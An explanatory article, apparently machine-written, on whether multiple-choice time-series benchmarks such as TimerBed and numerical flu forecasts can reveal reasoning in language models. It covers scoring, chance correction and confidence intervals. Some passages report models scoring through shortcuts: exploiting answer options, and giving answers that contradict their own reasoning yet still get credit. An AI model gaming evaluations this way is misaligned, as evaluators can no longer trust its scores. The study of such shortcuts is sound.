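# Can fixed-choice benchmarks show whether language models reason, and can numerical forecasts?

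## What are fixed-choice and open-ended tasks, and why does the difference matter?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. To test whether a model can reason, they often have it pick each answer from a list. Scores on a fixed-choice task like this are easy to interpret because each answer is right or wrong, and blind guessing among four options gets about a quarter of them right.

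In an open-ended numerical task, the model has to produce one or more numbers, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. A good or bad score is much harder to interpret than in a fixed-choice task, especially when the numbers lie in the future. This problem is very common with time series, which are sequences of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace, a share price or weekly hospital admissions.

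### Four tasks on one short series

Each week, US hospitals report how many patients they admitted with laboratory-confirmed influenza. The medical news site ContagionLive (2026) gives 9,944 admissions for the week ending 13 December 2025 and nearly twice as many for the week after. For the week ending 27 December, the *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives 33,301. These three weeks form a very short time series that is enough to show the main kinds of task.

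In classification, the model assigns each series in the test to one of the same few categories. If the categories are "rising", "flat" and "falling", these three weeks are "rising".

Each multiple-choice question has its own set of answer options. An example is "By roughly what factor did admissions grow from the first week to the last: 1.5, 2, 3.3 or 5?", where the correct answer is 3.3.

Forecasting means predicting values that come after the available data. For example, a forecaster might be asked how many flu admissions hospitals will report for the week ending 3 January. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) shows that admissions had just peaked, but after three weeks of steep growth most people would probably guess more than 33,301.

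Imputation means filling in missing values inside a series. If the middle week is missing, a straight line between its neighbours gives about 21,600 admissions, and a constant growth rate gives about 18,200. Both methods are sensible, and the reported figure, a little under 19,900, lies between the two estimates.

Forecasting is closely related to imputation, since a forecast fills a gap that has observed data only before it. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), the first version of the influenza model Influpaint used an algorithm for inpainting (filling in the missing part of an image) to generate the coming weeks, but these did not line up properly with the observed weeks.

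Some benchmarks mix all these tasks. *BEDTime* (2025) describes one called Time-MQA, which has about 192,000 question-answer pairs. Its builders score forecasts and filled gaps by the size of the error, and most other answers by whether they are correct.

### What counts as reasoning

A workable definition of reasoning is deriving an answer from a question and some data through intermediate steps. *A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers* (Liu, Liu and Prakash, 2024), which introduced the time-series reasoning benchmark TimerBed, defines it as finding a path P, a sequence of intermediate steps, that leads from a question Q and a series X to the correct answer A.

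Calculating the growth factor above only requires finding the first and last counts and dividing 33,301 by 9,944, which gives about 3.3. A cardiologist diagnosing atrial fibrillation from a heart trace has more to do. The cardiologist checks whether the beats come at irregular intervals, whether the small wave that normally precedes each beat is missing, and whether rapid fibrillatory waves run through the trace. No single sign is conclusive, so the cardiologist has to consider them together.

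Researchers differ on whether reasoning steps have to be visible. In *Towards Interpretable and Trustworthy Time Series Reasoning*, Pan, Ning and colleagues (2025) define reasoning as producing both an output and a path, but they allow the path to stay inside the model's internal computations. In *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort methods by what an outsider can observe. If a method shows no steps as text or as calls to other software, they classify it as "direct reasoning" with an empty trace, while granting that the model may have reasoned internally. Although nobody can check hidden steps by reading them, the broader definition seems better for judging ability, because a model, like a person, may work something out without writing it down.

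In practice, evaluators mostly score only the answer. TimerBed, for example, includes the path to an answer in its definition of reasoning but does not score that path. Its prompt ends with a template that has room only for the chosen option, and the score is the share of correct choices. Even when the researchers told models to work step by step, the score covered only the final choice. Pan and colleagues complain that most existing benchmarks score only the answer, which makes it hard to tell sound reasoning from unsound. Chang and colleagues call scores of final outputs "necessary but not sufficient", because two systems can get similar scores when only one of them gives a faithful account of how it reached its answers.

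### The question the TimerBed authors left open

TimerBed has six tasks, from picking out whale calls in underwater recordings to diagnosing heart rhythms, and Liu and colleagues set up all six as classification. In an appendix on limitations, they concede that for other kinds of time-series analysis "it remains unclear whether task performance can reveal reasoning ability". They explain that forecasting and imputation require specific sequences of numbers and are typically "open-ended". For example, an unforeseen influenza outbreak that begins during the forecast period can change the final figures, so that a model that reasoned well from all the information it had still scores badly. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

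One of them, B. Aditya Prakash, also co-authored the study they cite for this example, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In FluSight, a challenge run by CDC, research teams submit forecasts of influenza admissions every week, and CDC combines them into one "ensemble" forecast. The ensemble did well overall but did poorly when admissions changed quickly. Its 95% ranges should contain the true value 95% of the time, but in the worst week of 2022–23, the ranges for forecasts four weeks ahead contained it only 15% of the time.

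On 10 December 2025, using data up to 6 December, the ensemble forecast that the week ending 27 December would likely bring 5,400 to 26,800 flu hospital admissions, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025). The first count for that week was 33,301, above even that very wide range, and CDC put the peak above 40,000 in its evaluation after the season. The ensemble still ranked seventh of 39 models over the whole season, so this bad miss came from one of the better forecasters.

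The miss alone cannot show whether the rise was unforeseeable, because the error would look the same if the forecaster had overlooked something or claimed too much certainty. Laboratory data from that winter contained information that a column of past admissions does not. Of the A(H3N2) viruses (the dominant type) that CDC had genetically characterised by the end of December, 90.5% belonged to a branch called subclade K. Only 3 of 59 tested A(H3N2) viruses reacted well with antibodies raised against the vaccine's reference strain. CDC does not attribute the December surge to what these tests found, and the surge may have had other causes.

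The outbreak argument is also weaker for imputation than for forecasting, although Liu and colleagues treat the two together. Someone filling a gap can see the data that come after it, including signs of any outbreak that outlasts the gap. Only an event that begins and ends inside the gap leaves no trace in those data.

### Listed answers and determined answers

Part of the trouble is that the word "open-ended" runs together two properties of a task. One is whether the task lists the possible answers. The other is whether the input determines the right answer, meaning that the answer follows from the material given plus general knowledge. An undetermined answer also depends on things the model cannot observe. Any combination of the two properties is possible:

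| | The input determines the answer | The answer also depends on things the model cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| **The task lists the options** | Which of four categories fits this heart trace: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm, or too noisy to classify? | Asked on 10 December: will hospitals report more than 30,000 influenza admissions for the week ending 27 December, yes or no? |
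| **The model produces the answer itself** | By how many did weekly admissions rise, if they went from 9,944 to 33,301? | Asked on 10 December: how many influenza admissions will hospitals report for the week ending 27 December? |

The heart-trace question comes from TimerBed. Doctors assigned the correct labels by reading the traces, so the evidence for the answer is in the data. The subtraction has no options, but only 23,357 is right, so an open-ended numerical task can have a definite answer. On 10 December, nobody could derive the answer to the yes-or-no question about late December, even though it had only two options. The influenza forecast has no options and its answer can't be derived in advance, which is the case that worried Liu and colleagues.

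Some TimerBed tasks list the possible answers but don't provide enough data to determine which is right. In one, the model has to identify a computer as a desktop or a laptop from 24 hours of electricity use. In another, it has to use a phone's motion sensor data to identify whether the owner is walking, climbing stairs, sitting and so on. Liu and colleagues call these tasks "probabilistic" because the right answer depends partly on personal habits that the data do not include. Turning every task into classification therefore did not remove unobserved causes.

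In practice, they sorted the tasks by where the labels came from. A task counts as deterministic if experts labelled the data by looking at the signal, and as probabilistic if the labels recorded what people actually did or owned. This rule is reasonable but rough, because an expert label shows that at least one person got from the data to that answer, not that every competent expert would.

Whether an answer is determined also depends on when somebody asks. Someone asking on 10 December had to forecast the count for 27 December, but someone asking in January could look it up. Answers can be determined to different degrees. The neighbouring hours in a smooth temperature record nearly determine a missing one, but a share-price chart doesn't come close to determining next month's price.

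### How evaluators score the answers

Fixed-choice answers can be scored simply by counting the correct ones. Scoring numerical and probability forecasts requires measuring how far they were from the outcome, and six measures cover most of the work on this subject. Suppose a forecaster knows only that there were 9,944 admissions in the week ending 13 December. The forecaster predicts 20,000 for the week ending 27 December and gives a 30% chance that the count will pass 30,000, so answers "no" when asked whether it will. The first reported count is 33,301.

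| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of questions with a correct answer | 0 out of 1 |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average size of the misses, whatever their direction | 13,301 admissions |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average of the squared misses, so large misses dominate | About 177 million |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | Mean absolute error divided by that of a naive baseline, here repeating the last known value | 13,301 / 23,357 = 0.57 |
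| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | Distance between the whole predicted distribution and the outcome | 13,301 if all the probability sits on 20,000; lower if some of it moves towards 33,301 |
| Brier score | Squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |

Lower is better for everything except accuracy. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, so 0.49 is poor.

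FluSight scores the ranges a forecaster gives using the weighted interval score, which is related to the CRPS. It adds the width of each range to a penalty for any outcome outside it. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) gives the formula for a single range, and for a 95% range the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range. Forecasters therefore lose points for giving very wide ranges, and they lose far more for a narrow range in the wrong place.

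We can't judge whether an error of 13,301 admissions is good or bad without something to compare it with. MASE compares it with the error from repeating the last value, and a score of 0.57 means the forecast did better than that. The score doesn't measure whether the forecaster reasoned. This limitation would matter less if forecasting scores reliably rose and fell with other signs of reasoning, but the evidence so far is mixed.

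*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compared three ordinary language models with counterparts built for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning model GPT-5 forecast better than GPT-4o, but the reasoning models from Google and DeepSeek did significantly worse than their ordinary counterparts. Forecasting skill appeared unrelated to scores in mathematics and science. It correlated more with factual knowledge and the ability to handle long, mixed inputs. These correlations rest on only six models. By contrast, *TFRBench* (2026) found that models whose written reasoning was rated higher by a language model also made forecasts with lower error (MASE).

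Whether a method appears to help can depend on the task used to test it. Liu and colleagues proposed VL-Time, which shows the model a plot of the series instead of the raw numbers. *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (2026) compares VL-Time with plain prompting. VL-Time did worse on forecasting (a squared error of 37.3 against 26.5), much better on questions about a series' maximum (a squared error of 22.4 against 52.3), and about the same on question answering (61% accuracy against 62%).

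## Why is a fixed-choice score easy to interpret?

A fixed-choice score is easy to interpret because evaluators know before the test roughly how blind guessing and perfect reasoning would score. With k equally likely options, blind guessing gets about 1/k of the questions right. If the material determines every answer, a perfect reasoner gets close to 100%, losing points only to mistakes in the answer key. For a forecast of hospital admissions, nobody knows how small an error the best possible forecaster would have made.

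Marking is also easy, since a program can compare the chosen option with the key. Free-text answers take more work. *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* used a second language model to judge whether each free-text answer agreed with the reference answer, and then had to check that model's judgments against those of human annotators.

### Correcting for guessing

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing when there are two options, but it is well above chance when there are seven. A standard correction puts both on the same scale:

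corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

After correction for guessing, blind guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect score stays at 1. The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If each question has k options, the model's expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the corrected score, (accuracy − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k). In practice a model may rule out some options without knowing the answer, so it's safer to treat the corrected score as a common scale than as the share of answers the model knows.

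Correcting for guessing can make one of two equal scores look better than the other. *TSAQA* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 210,000 questions about time series, some of which ask what comes next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82% right when judging a single proposed continuation as true or false, and 82% when picking the right one from four. After correction, the scores are 64% and 76%.

The chance level for a question with k options is 1/k only if each option is the right answer equally often. If 90% of a set of underwater recordings contained no whale, a model could score 90% by always answering "no whale". Evaluators usually avoid this by testing on the same number of examples from each category.

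### TimerBed's tasks and first results

Liu and colleagues divided TimerBed into three types of task with two datasets each. In the "simple deterministic" tasks, a single feature determines the answer. A short, rising "whoop" shows that a recording contains a right whale's call, and each of seven types of lightning event has its own pattern of radio power. In the "complex deterministic" tasks, doctors combine several signs to identify heart rhythms and muscle disorders. Experts labelled all four datasets by examining the signals.

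The two "probabilistic" tasks are the desktop-or-laptop task (251 users) and the activity task (30 users) described earlier. Their answers depend partly on users' unrecorded habits.

Liu and colleagues tested four language models. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4 accept only text, while Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o also accept images. At first, all four received each series as a long string of numbers. The researchers tried three ways of prompting:

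- zero-shot, which gives only the question and the options
- chain of thought, which adds an instruction to solve the problem step by step
- few-shot, which first shows the model one to six solved examples per category

If a model declined to answer, the researchers repeated the query until it picked an option, so a model that couldn't work out the answer had to guess. They compared the language models with eight supervised models, which are conventional time-series programs trained on labelled examples of each task.

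The language models mostly scored near chance when given raw numbers. Step-by-step instructions helped slightly, and solved examples often lowered scores. On whale calls, all twelve combinations of model and prompting method scored exactly 50%. Random guesses would have produced scores scattered around 50%, so the models were probably giving the same answer to every recording, which gets exactly half right on a balanced test.

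Liu and colleagues blame the format of the input. A whale recording has 4,000 measurements and took up to 60,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). Even a model with room for 128,000 tokens could be given only one solved example, although the task has two categories. Many useful clues, such as a rising pitch, are also hard to find in a list of numbers.

### What changed when the model saw plots

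Liu and colleagues proposed a method called VL-Time in response. First, the model reads a description of the task, decides whether a plot over time or a plot of frequencies would be more useful, and lists clues to look for, such as the regularity of the heartbeat. It does this once per task. Then it receives the plot of each series with the clues and works through the problem step by step. A plot of a whale recording takes only 85 tokens.

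The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o and of the best of the eight supervised models. The last column gives GPT-4o's chance-corrected results with plots and examples.

| Task | Options | Numbers and examples | Plots only | Plots and examples | Best supervised model | Plots and examples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale calls | 2 | 50% | 70% | 91% | 82% | 82% |
| Lightning events | 7 | 36% | 25% | 64% | 62% | 58% |
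| Heart rhythms | 4 | 31% | 26% | 44% | 26% | 25% |
| Muscle disorders | 3 | 33% | 33% | 92% | 87% | 88% |
| Desktop or laptop | 2 | 50% | 51% | 64% | 67% | 27% |
| Activities | 6 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 67% | 90% | 60% |

When given plots and a few examples, GPT-4o beat all eight supervised models on the four deterministic tasks. It beat four of them on desktops and laptops and only one on activities.

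Corrected for guessing, GPT-4o's results on the two tasks differ widely, although it "beat all supervised models" on both. For whale calls, 91.03% with two options becomes (0.9103 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 82% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. For heart rhythms, 43.75% with four options becomes (0.4375 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 25%.

Liu and colleagues describe the gain from plots as a relative improvement, which averages 140% and reaches 433%. The 433% comes from activity recognition, where accuracy rose from 12.5% to 66.67%. Blind guessing gets 16.67% on that task, so the 433% is relative to a below-chance score and means very little. The corrected score of 60% is more informative.

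### How many questions were there?

A test score is an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of the same kind. If n independent questions give an accuracy of p, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 70% has a standard error of half a percentage point on a test with 8,217 questions and 13 percentage points on a test with 12.

Liu and colleagues tested the language models on a class-balanced subset of each test set, partly to limit costs. They don't give the subsets' sizes, but readers can estimate them from the scores. On muscle disorders, GPT-4o's 91.67% is 11/12, and the few-shot scores with raw numbers (16.67%, 33.33% and 41.67%) are also twelfths, which suggests 12 recordings. The same reasoning suggests 28 recordings for lightning, 16 for heart rhythms and 24 for activities. All four sizes work out to four recordings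 per category, as expected from a balanced sample. The desktop-or-laptop test probably had 22 recordings. For whale calls, 91.03% is 71/78, which could mean 78 recordings or an average over three runs on 26.

The usual error estimate is unreliable on tests this small. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which for 11 out of 12 gives 76% to 107%. For 12 out of 12, the standard error is zero, so the interval implies complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

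Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, whose ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The Wilson interval never goes below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width when every answer is right. For 11 out of 12, it runs from 65% to 99%. Applied to GPT-4o's results with plots and examples, it gives:

| Task | Probable result | 95% interval | Chance level | Best supervised model |
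|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale calls | 71 of 78 | 83% to 96% | 50% | 82% |
| Lightning events | 18 of 28 | 46% to 79% | 14% | 62% |
| Heart rhythms | 7 of 16 | 23% to 67% | 25% | 26% |
| Muscle disorders | 11 of 12 | 65% to 99% | 33% | 87% |
| Desktop or laptop | 14 of 22 | 43% to 80% | 50% | 67% |
| Activities | 16 of 24 | 47% to 82% | 17% | 90% |

GPT-4o clearly did better than guessing on four of the six tasks. Its results on heart rhythms and on desktops and laptops are consistent with guessing.

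The claim that GPT-4o beat all eight supervised models on the deterministic tasks is weaker. For lightning, heart rhythms and muscle disorders, the best supervised score lies inside GPT-4o's interval. For whale calls it lies just outside, but if the test had only 26 recordings, the interval widens to about 74% to 97% and includes that score. The supervised models were also scored on the larger original test sets where those had labels, so the two groups weren't tested on the same questions.

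Even these intervals may be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues point out that questions that share a source, such as a passage of text, aren't independent. The activity recordings come from only 30 people, so some of the 24 test recordings may well come from the same person.

### A low score need not mean poor reasoning

GPT-4o scored 50% on whale calls with raw numbers and examples, 70% with plots alone and 91% with plots and examples. The model was the same throughout, so the 50% can't have measured a fixed ability to reason about whale calls. When Liu and colleagues removed the planning step and plotted every recording over time instead of by frequency, the zero-shot score fell back to near chance.

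A model may also hold information that its answers don't reflect. Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, tested three open models on five of the TimerBed tasks and one other dataset. They first asked each model to choose an option. They then recorded the model's internal activity after it had read the same prompt, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the category from that activity. They scored both methods with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a method finds most members of each category and wrongly includes few others.

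With both numbers and plots as input, the models' own answers scored only 0.15 to 0.26 on average, while the probes averaged 0.61 to 0.67. On whale calls, two of the three models scored 0.19, which is what a model would get by always giving the rarer answer.

The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples that the prompted models never saw. Schumacher and colleagues checked for this by training a probe on an untrained network with random weights. That probe still averaged 0.58, and it reached 0.93 on muscle disorders, so most of the gap between prompting and probing comes from the probe's training. The results with plots alone are more convincing, because probes on the trained models averaged 0.60 to 0.68, against 0.17 for the random network. The trained models had evidently picked up information from the plots that they failed to use when choosing an answer,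 although this doesn't show that they reasoned with it.

### How later models have done

Later models haven't solved TimerBed. In *From Recognition to Understanding*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, on all six tasks without solved examples. Its weighted average was 40%, compared with 33% for guessing. On whale calls it scored 61%, below the 70% that the much older GPT-4o had scored with plots alone.

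The same researchers also built TSCognition, a multiple-choice benchmark that pairs each set of series with text about the situation. GPT-5.1 scored between 57% and 77% on its five kinds of question, where guessing would score about 23%. Some of that may come from clues in the wording, which sometimes let a model choose correctly without using the data. Still, the 40% on TimerBed isn't enough to conclude that GPT-5.1 can't reason about time series. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

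*Multimodal Collaborative Debate* reran VL-Time without solved examples on a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, and accuracy on TimerBed averaged 33%, barely above the 32% expected from guessing. Here too, a different set-up changed the same model's score. Accuracy rose to 42% when the researchers assigned the text, the plots and the numbers to separate copies of the model and had further copies check their claims.

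Models trained on the tasks do much better. In *TimeMaster*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on about 1,000 worked answers per task, written by GPT-4o. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for using the right format and choosing the right label. It averaged 75% on TimerBed, compared with 70% for GPT-4o with plots and examples. On muscle disorders it scored 100%. The other scores on that task are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably had 41 recordings, which would give a 95% interval of 91% to 100%.

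Zhang and colleagues also publish a case in which the score did not reflect a contradiction between their model's reasoning and its answer. Given data on a computer's electricity use, the model generated a long argument that the pattern fitted a laptop, then gave the correct answer, "Desktop". The marking program and the training reward both gave full credit because neither compared the answer with the reasoning.

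### Listing the options doesn't make an answer determined

As the first section showed, two TimerBed tasks are fixed-choice even though the data may not determine the answer. For these tasks, evaluators know the chance level but not the highest achievable score. GPT-4o got 64% on telling desktops from laptops, and the 36% it got wrong includes both cases it should have worked out and cases that nobody could have settled from electricity use alone. Similarly, when an unforeseen outbreak makes a forecast wrong, an evaluator has trouble telling how much of the error was avoidable.

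The best score that any method has achieved gives a rough lower bound on the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues reached 84% on desktops and laptops, so roughly 20 points of GPT-4o's error look avoidable. A model trained by Qiu and colleagues reached 93% on activities, so the motion data must come close to determining what a person is doing, even though Liu and colleagues class the task as probabilistic.

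Heart rhythms show why this method can only give a lower bound on the best possible score. All eight supervised models scored between 22% and 26%, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the traces do contain useful information, since doctors had assigned the labels by reading such traces, and the model of Zhang and colleagues later reached 60%.

The "deterministic" and "probabilistic" labels are therefore a poor guide to the achievable score. They describe how the data were collected. The only way to find out how much can be inferred from the data is to have good models or human experts try.

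### The objection that these tasks are too narrow

In *Achieving Time Series Reasoning Requires Rethinking Model Design, Tasks Formulation, and Evaluation*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that easily scored tasks leave out most of what people need from time-series reasoning. They reviewed 20 influential papers and found that the usual tasks, including classification, next-value prediction and template questions, are "well-defined but narrow".

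Kong and colleagues give the example of a realistic task in which a financial analyst has to explain why a share fell by about 15% in a week and recommend what to do. The analyst has to read the price and trading data, find relevant news, work out whether the whole sector fell or only this company, and check that the supposed cause came before the drop. The researchers argue that benchmarks rarely test this combination of steps, or how a model handles conflicting information, and that progress on benchmarks doesn't reliably carry over to such decisions.

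Jing and colleagues defend closed questions by arguing that different teams can mark them objectively and get the same result, whereas open-ended answers are hard to standardise. This is an advantage for comparing models. In their zero-shot test, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 65%, and anyone with the questions and the answer key can repeat the calculation.

Objective marking is only as reliable as the answer key, though. For two of the six TSAQA tasks, describing a series and comparing two series, GPT-4o wrote the questions and proposed the answers. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then helped to settle the key by consensus. These are the same four commercial models that TSAQA tests. GPT-4.1 scored 93% on the true-or-false questions about describing a series, perhaps partly because it had helped to settle the key. It scored 56% on spotting anomalies,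 where the data came from existing anomaly-detection benchmarks and guessing would score 50%. A small open model reached 91% on that task after training, so the questions were answerable.

Test builders can widen the range of fixed-choice questions and still mark them easily. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) began with a multiple-choice exam on artificial time series, covering skills such as recognising patterns and causality. They then used language-model agents to generate exams from real data on health care, finance and weather. They report that language models' performance "remains limited" on both kinds of exam. TSCognition includes questions about what to do in a given situation, and GPT-5.1 got 72% to 77% of them right.

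In those questions, however, someone else has already thought of the possible actions and decided which one is best. Qiu and colleagues concede that multiple choice "may not fully capture open-ended reasoning". Kong and colleagues are right that a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model could do the analyst's job. It is still decent evidence about the narrower skill the questions test, if the answer key is sound and there are enough questions.

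A longer list of question types wouldn't fully close the gap either. The analyst's final recommendation to buy, hold or sell is already a choice among three options. Evaluators could mark it automatically against how the share price then moved, but that movement would depend partly on news that came out after the recommendation.

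## Can a model choose correctly without reasoning through the problem?

A model can pick the right option without working through the problem. Two common ways are to answer without the data, when general knowledge or a clue in the question is enough, and to use the list of options to narrow down the answer.

The earlier question about the factor by which admissions grew had the options 1.5, 2, 3.3 and 5. A model that had never seen the counts might still get full marks by picking 3.3, because it looks like the result of a division and the other three look made up. A model that had the counts but couldn't divide could also get full marks by multiplying 9,944 by each option and choosing the one whose product is closest to 33,301.

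### Answering without the data

Evaluators can use an input-removal test to check whether a model needs the data. They ask the same questions without the data and see whether the score falls to chance. If it stays high, the questions don't test whether a model can read the data.

Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, found this problem in their own questions. They had GPT-4 invent about 8,700 scenarios, each with a caption and a short program that generates a matching time series. GPT-4 then wrote 100,000 four-option "what if" questions about single series. For example, would a coffee shop's 2 p.m. sales peak change if half as many customers came at noon?

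The researchers wanted every question to depend on its series. For a series x, a question Q and a correct answer A, they wrote this requirement as

p(A | x, Q) ≫ p(A | Q)

In words, a model should be far more likely to give the correct answer when it sees the series than when it sees only the question. The single-series questions failed this requirement completely:

| Model | One series, hidden | One series, shown | Two series, hidden | Two series, shown |
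|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 78.4% | 78.8% | 24.7% | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 82.6% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4% | 88.2% | 29.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 51.3% | 52.7% |

Seeing the time series made almost no difference to any model's score. The models could answer from general knowledge and the short description that came with each question. The scores with one series shown, taken alone, could therefore have made GPT-4 look excellent at reading time series.

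Merrill and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions comparing two series, and threw out every question that GPT-3.5 could answer without seeing either. This removed almost half of the questions. Without the series, three of the four models then scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-4 still got 51%. Having written the questions may have helped GPT-4, but the result also shows that filtering with one model can leave many questions that a stronger model can answer.

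In another part of the study, answering correctly did depend on the series. The model saw only a list of values, without units or dates, and had to pick which of four captions described the scenario behind them. GPT-4 got 33.5% right, while ten people with data-science experience, looking at plots without axis labels, got 66.1%. The models tested are long out of date, so the gap is now mainly of historical interest, but the failure of the single-series questions is still a useful warning.

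An input-removal test can also give different results for different types of question in the same benchmark. In *QuAnTS*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025) created 150,000 questions about simulated human movements, such as how often a person performed an action. They trained a small language model on the questions and answers without the movement data. It scored 33.3% on questions with three options, the same as guessing, but 64.5% on yes-or-no questions.

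Divo and colleagues describe both results as close to random guessing and conclude that there are no shortcuts. This seems wrong for the yes-or-no questions. They are one of three types that split the 15,000 test questions about equally, so there should be around 5,000 of them, and 64.5% is about 20 standard errors above 50%. A version of the model that also received the movement data scored slightly lower, at 62.9%. The wording of the yes-or-no questions evidently contains clues to the answers, so a score of 63% on them is no evidence that a model has used the data.

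Readers can make this comparison themselves if a benchmark's builders publish both scores. *MMTS-BENCH* (2026), another time-series benchmark, includes results for models that received no time series.

### A task that requires the series

Several researchers from the 2024 study later built GAMETime, a benchmark whose questions do depend on the series. In *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used data from the sports network ESPN, which estimates each team's probability of winning throughout a game. They collected these estimates and the matching descriptions of play for 3,276 basketball games and 924 American football games.

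The model receives a short run of one team's win probabilities and must choose which of four lists describes the events of that period. In one basketball example, Team A's probability of winning jumps from 73.7% to 83.1% in a single step, so something good for Team A probably happened then. The three wrong lists come from other games. To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers chose games played after each model's training data ended and replaced the names of teams and players with labels such as "Player from Team A".

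OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, got 83% of the basketball questions and 75.5% of the football questions right. GPT-4o got 41% and 29%. Each score is based on 200 questions, and guessing would give 25%.

Tan and colleagues then changed the input in several ways. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Input | Basketball | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Win probabilities, names removed | 41% | 29% |
| No win probabilities | 28.5% | 18.5% |
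| Win probabilities from another game | 24% | 22% |
| Win probabilities and real names | 55% | 71% |
| Wrong options made by shuffling the correct events | 69.5% | 60% |

In basketball, GPT-4o fell to near chance when the series was missing or came from another game, so it must have been using the series. We can learn much less from the football result, because GPT-4o's original score of 29% was already consistent with guessing.

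The researchers ran these checks on seven models, not including o1. This is a minor limitation because all four options are real sequences of events from real games. Without the series or the names, nothing distinguishes the correct list from the others, so even a very good reasoner should score about 25%. The options also provide no clue to the answer in a balanced classification test such as TimerBed, because they are the same for every question.

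Using real names removes this protection. If the question names the teams, a model may only need to find the option that mentions their players. It may also have memorized details of the game during training. GPT-4o's football score rose from 29% to 71% with real names, although the model had learned nothing new about how events affect a team's chances.

Scores also rose when the wrong options were the correct events in shuffled order. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that models can use logical order when they reason. They may be right, but a model could also reject a shuffled list without looking at the win probabilities, because a rebound normally follows a missed shot. Removing the win probabilities from the shuffled version would show how much of the 69.5% score depends on them, but the published checks remove them only from the original version.

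Numbers in the options can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues also tested models on news about bitcoin, US trade, influenza and gasoline prices. If a news item mentions a price that also appears in the series, matching the two numbers is enough. The researchers therefore replaced all numbers in the options with symbols and asked 100 questions on each subject again. GPT-4o's scores changed as follows:

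| Subject | Numbers left in | Numbers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | 84% | 65% |
| US trade | 91% | 50% |
| Influenza | 62% | 33% |
| Gasoline price | 97% | 52% |

Tan and colleagues write that GPT-4o "consistently achieves over 50%" without the numbers, but they report 33% for influenza. With 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 43%, so GPT-4o may have been guessing.

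Scoring 83% on basketball is good evidence that o1 could connect a series with events, but weaker evidence that it worked through every event in each list. A single large swing in the win probability may be enough to rule out three options.

### Using the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from seeing a list of answers. They tested 27 language models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming, economics and general knowledge. They presented the problems in several ways:

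- the question without options
- the question with options
- the options without the question
- the question first, with the options appearing only after the model has written its reasoning
- versions in which "none of the above" replaces one of the options

The researchers kept the content of the problems the same. From benchmarks that were originally multiple choice, they dropped questions that make no sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following". For most of the benchmarks that originally had no options, they used existing versions whose wrong options were mistakes made by other models.

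The simplest measure of the gain would be the score with options minus the score without. But this would count lucky guesses, so Raman and colleagues subtract the effect of guessing:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is accuracy with options, A_FT is accuracy without them, and k is the number of options. They call E "exploitation", although "option-driven gain" is more neutral.

Suppose a model gets 60% right without options and 90% right with four options. If it guessed blindly on the 40% it couldn't answer, it would get a quarter of those right and reach 70%. Blind guessing therefore doesn't explain the other 20 points. The formula gives the same result: (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

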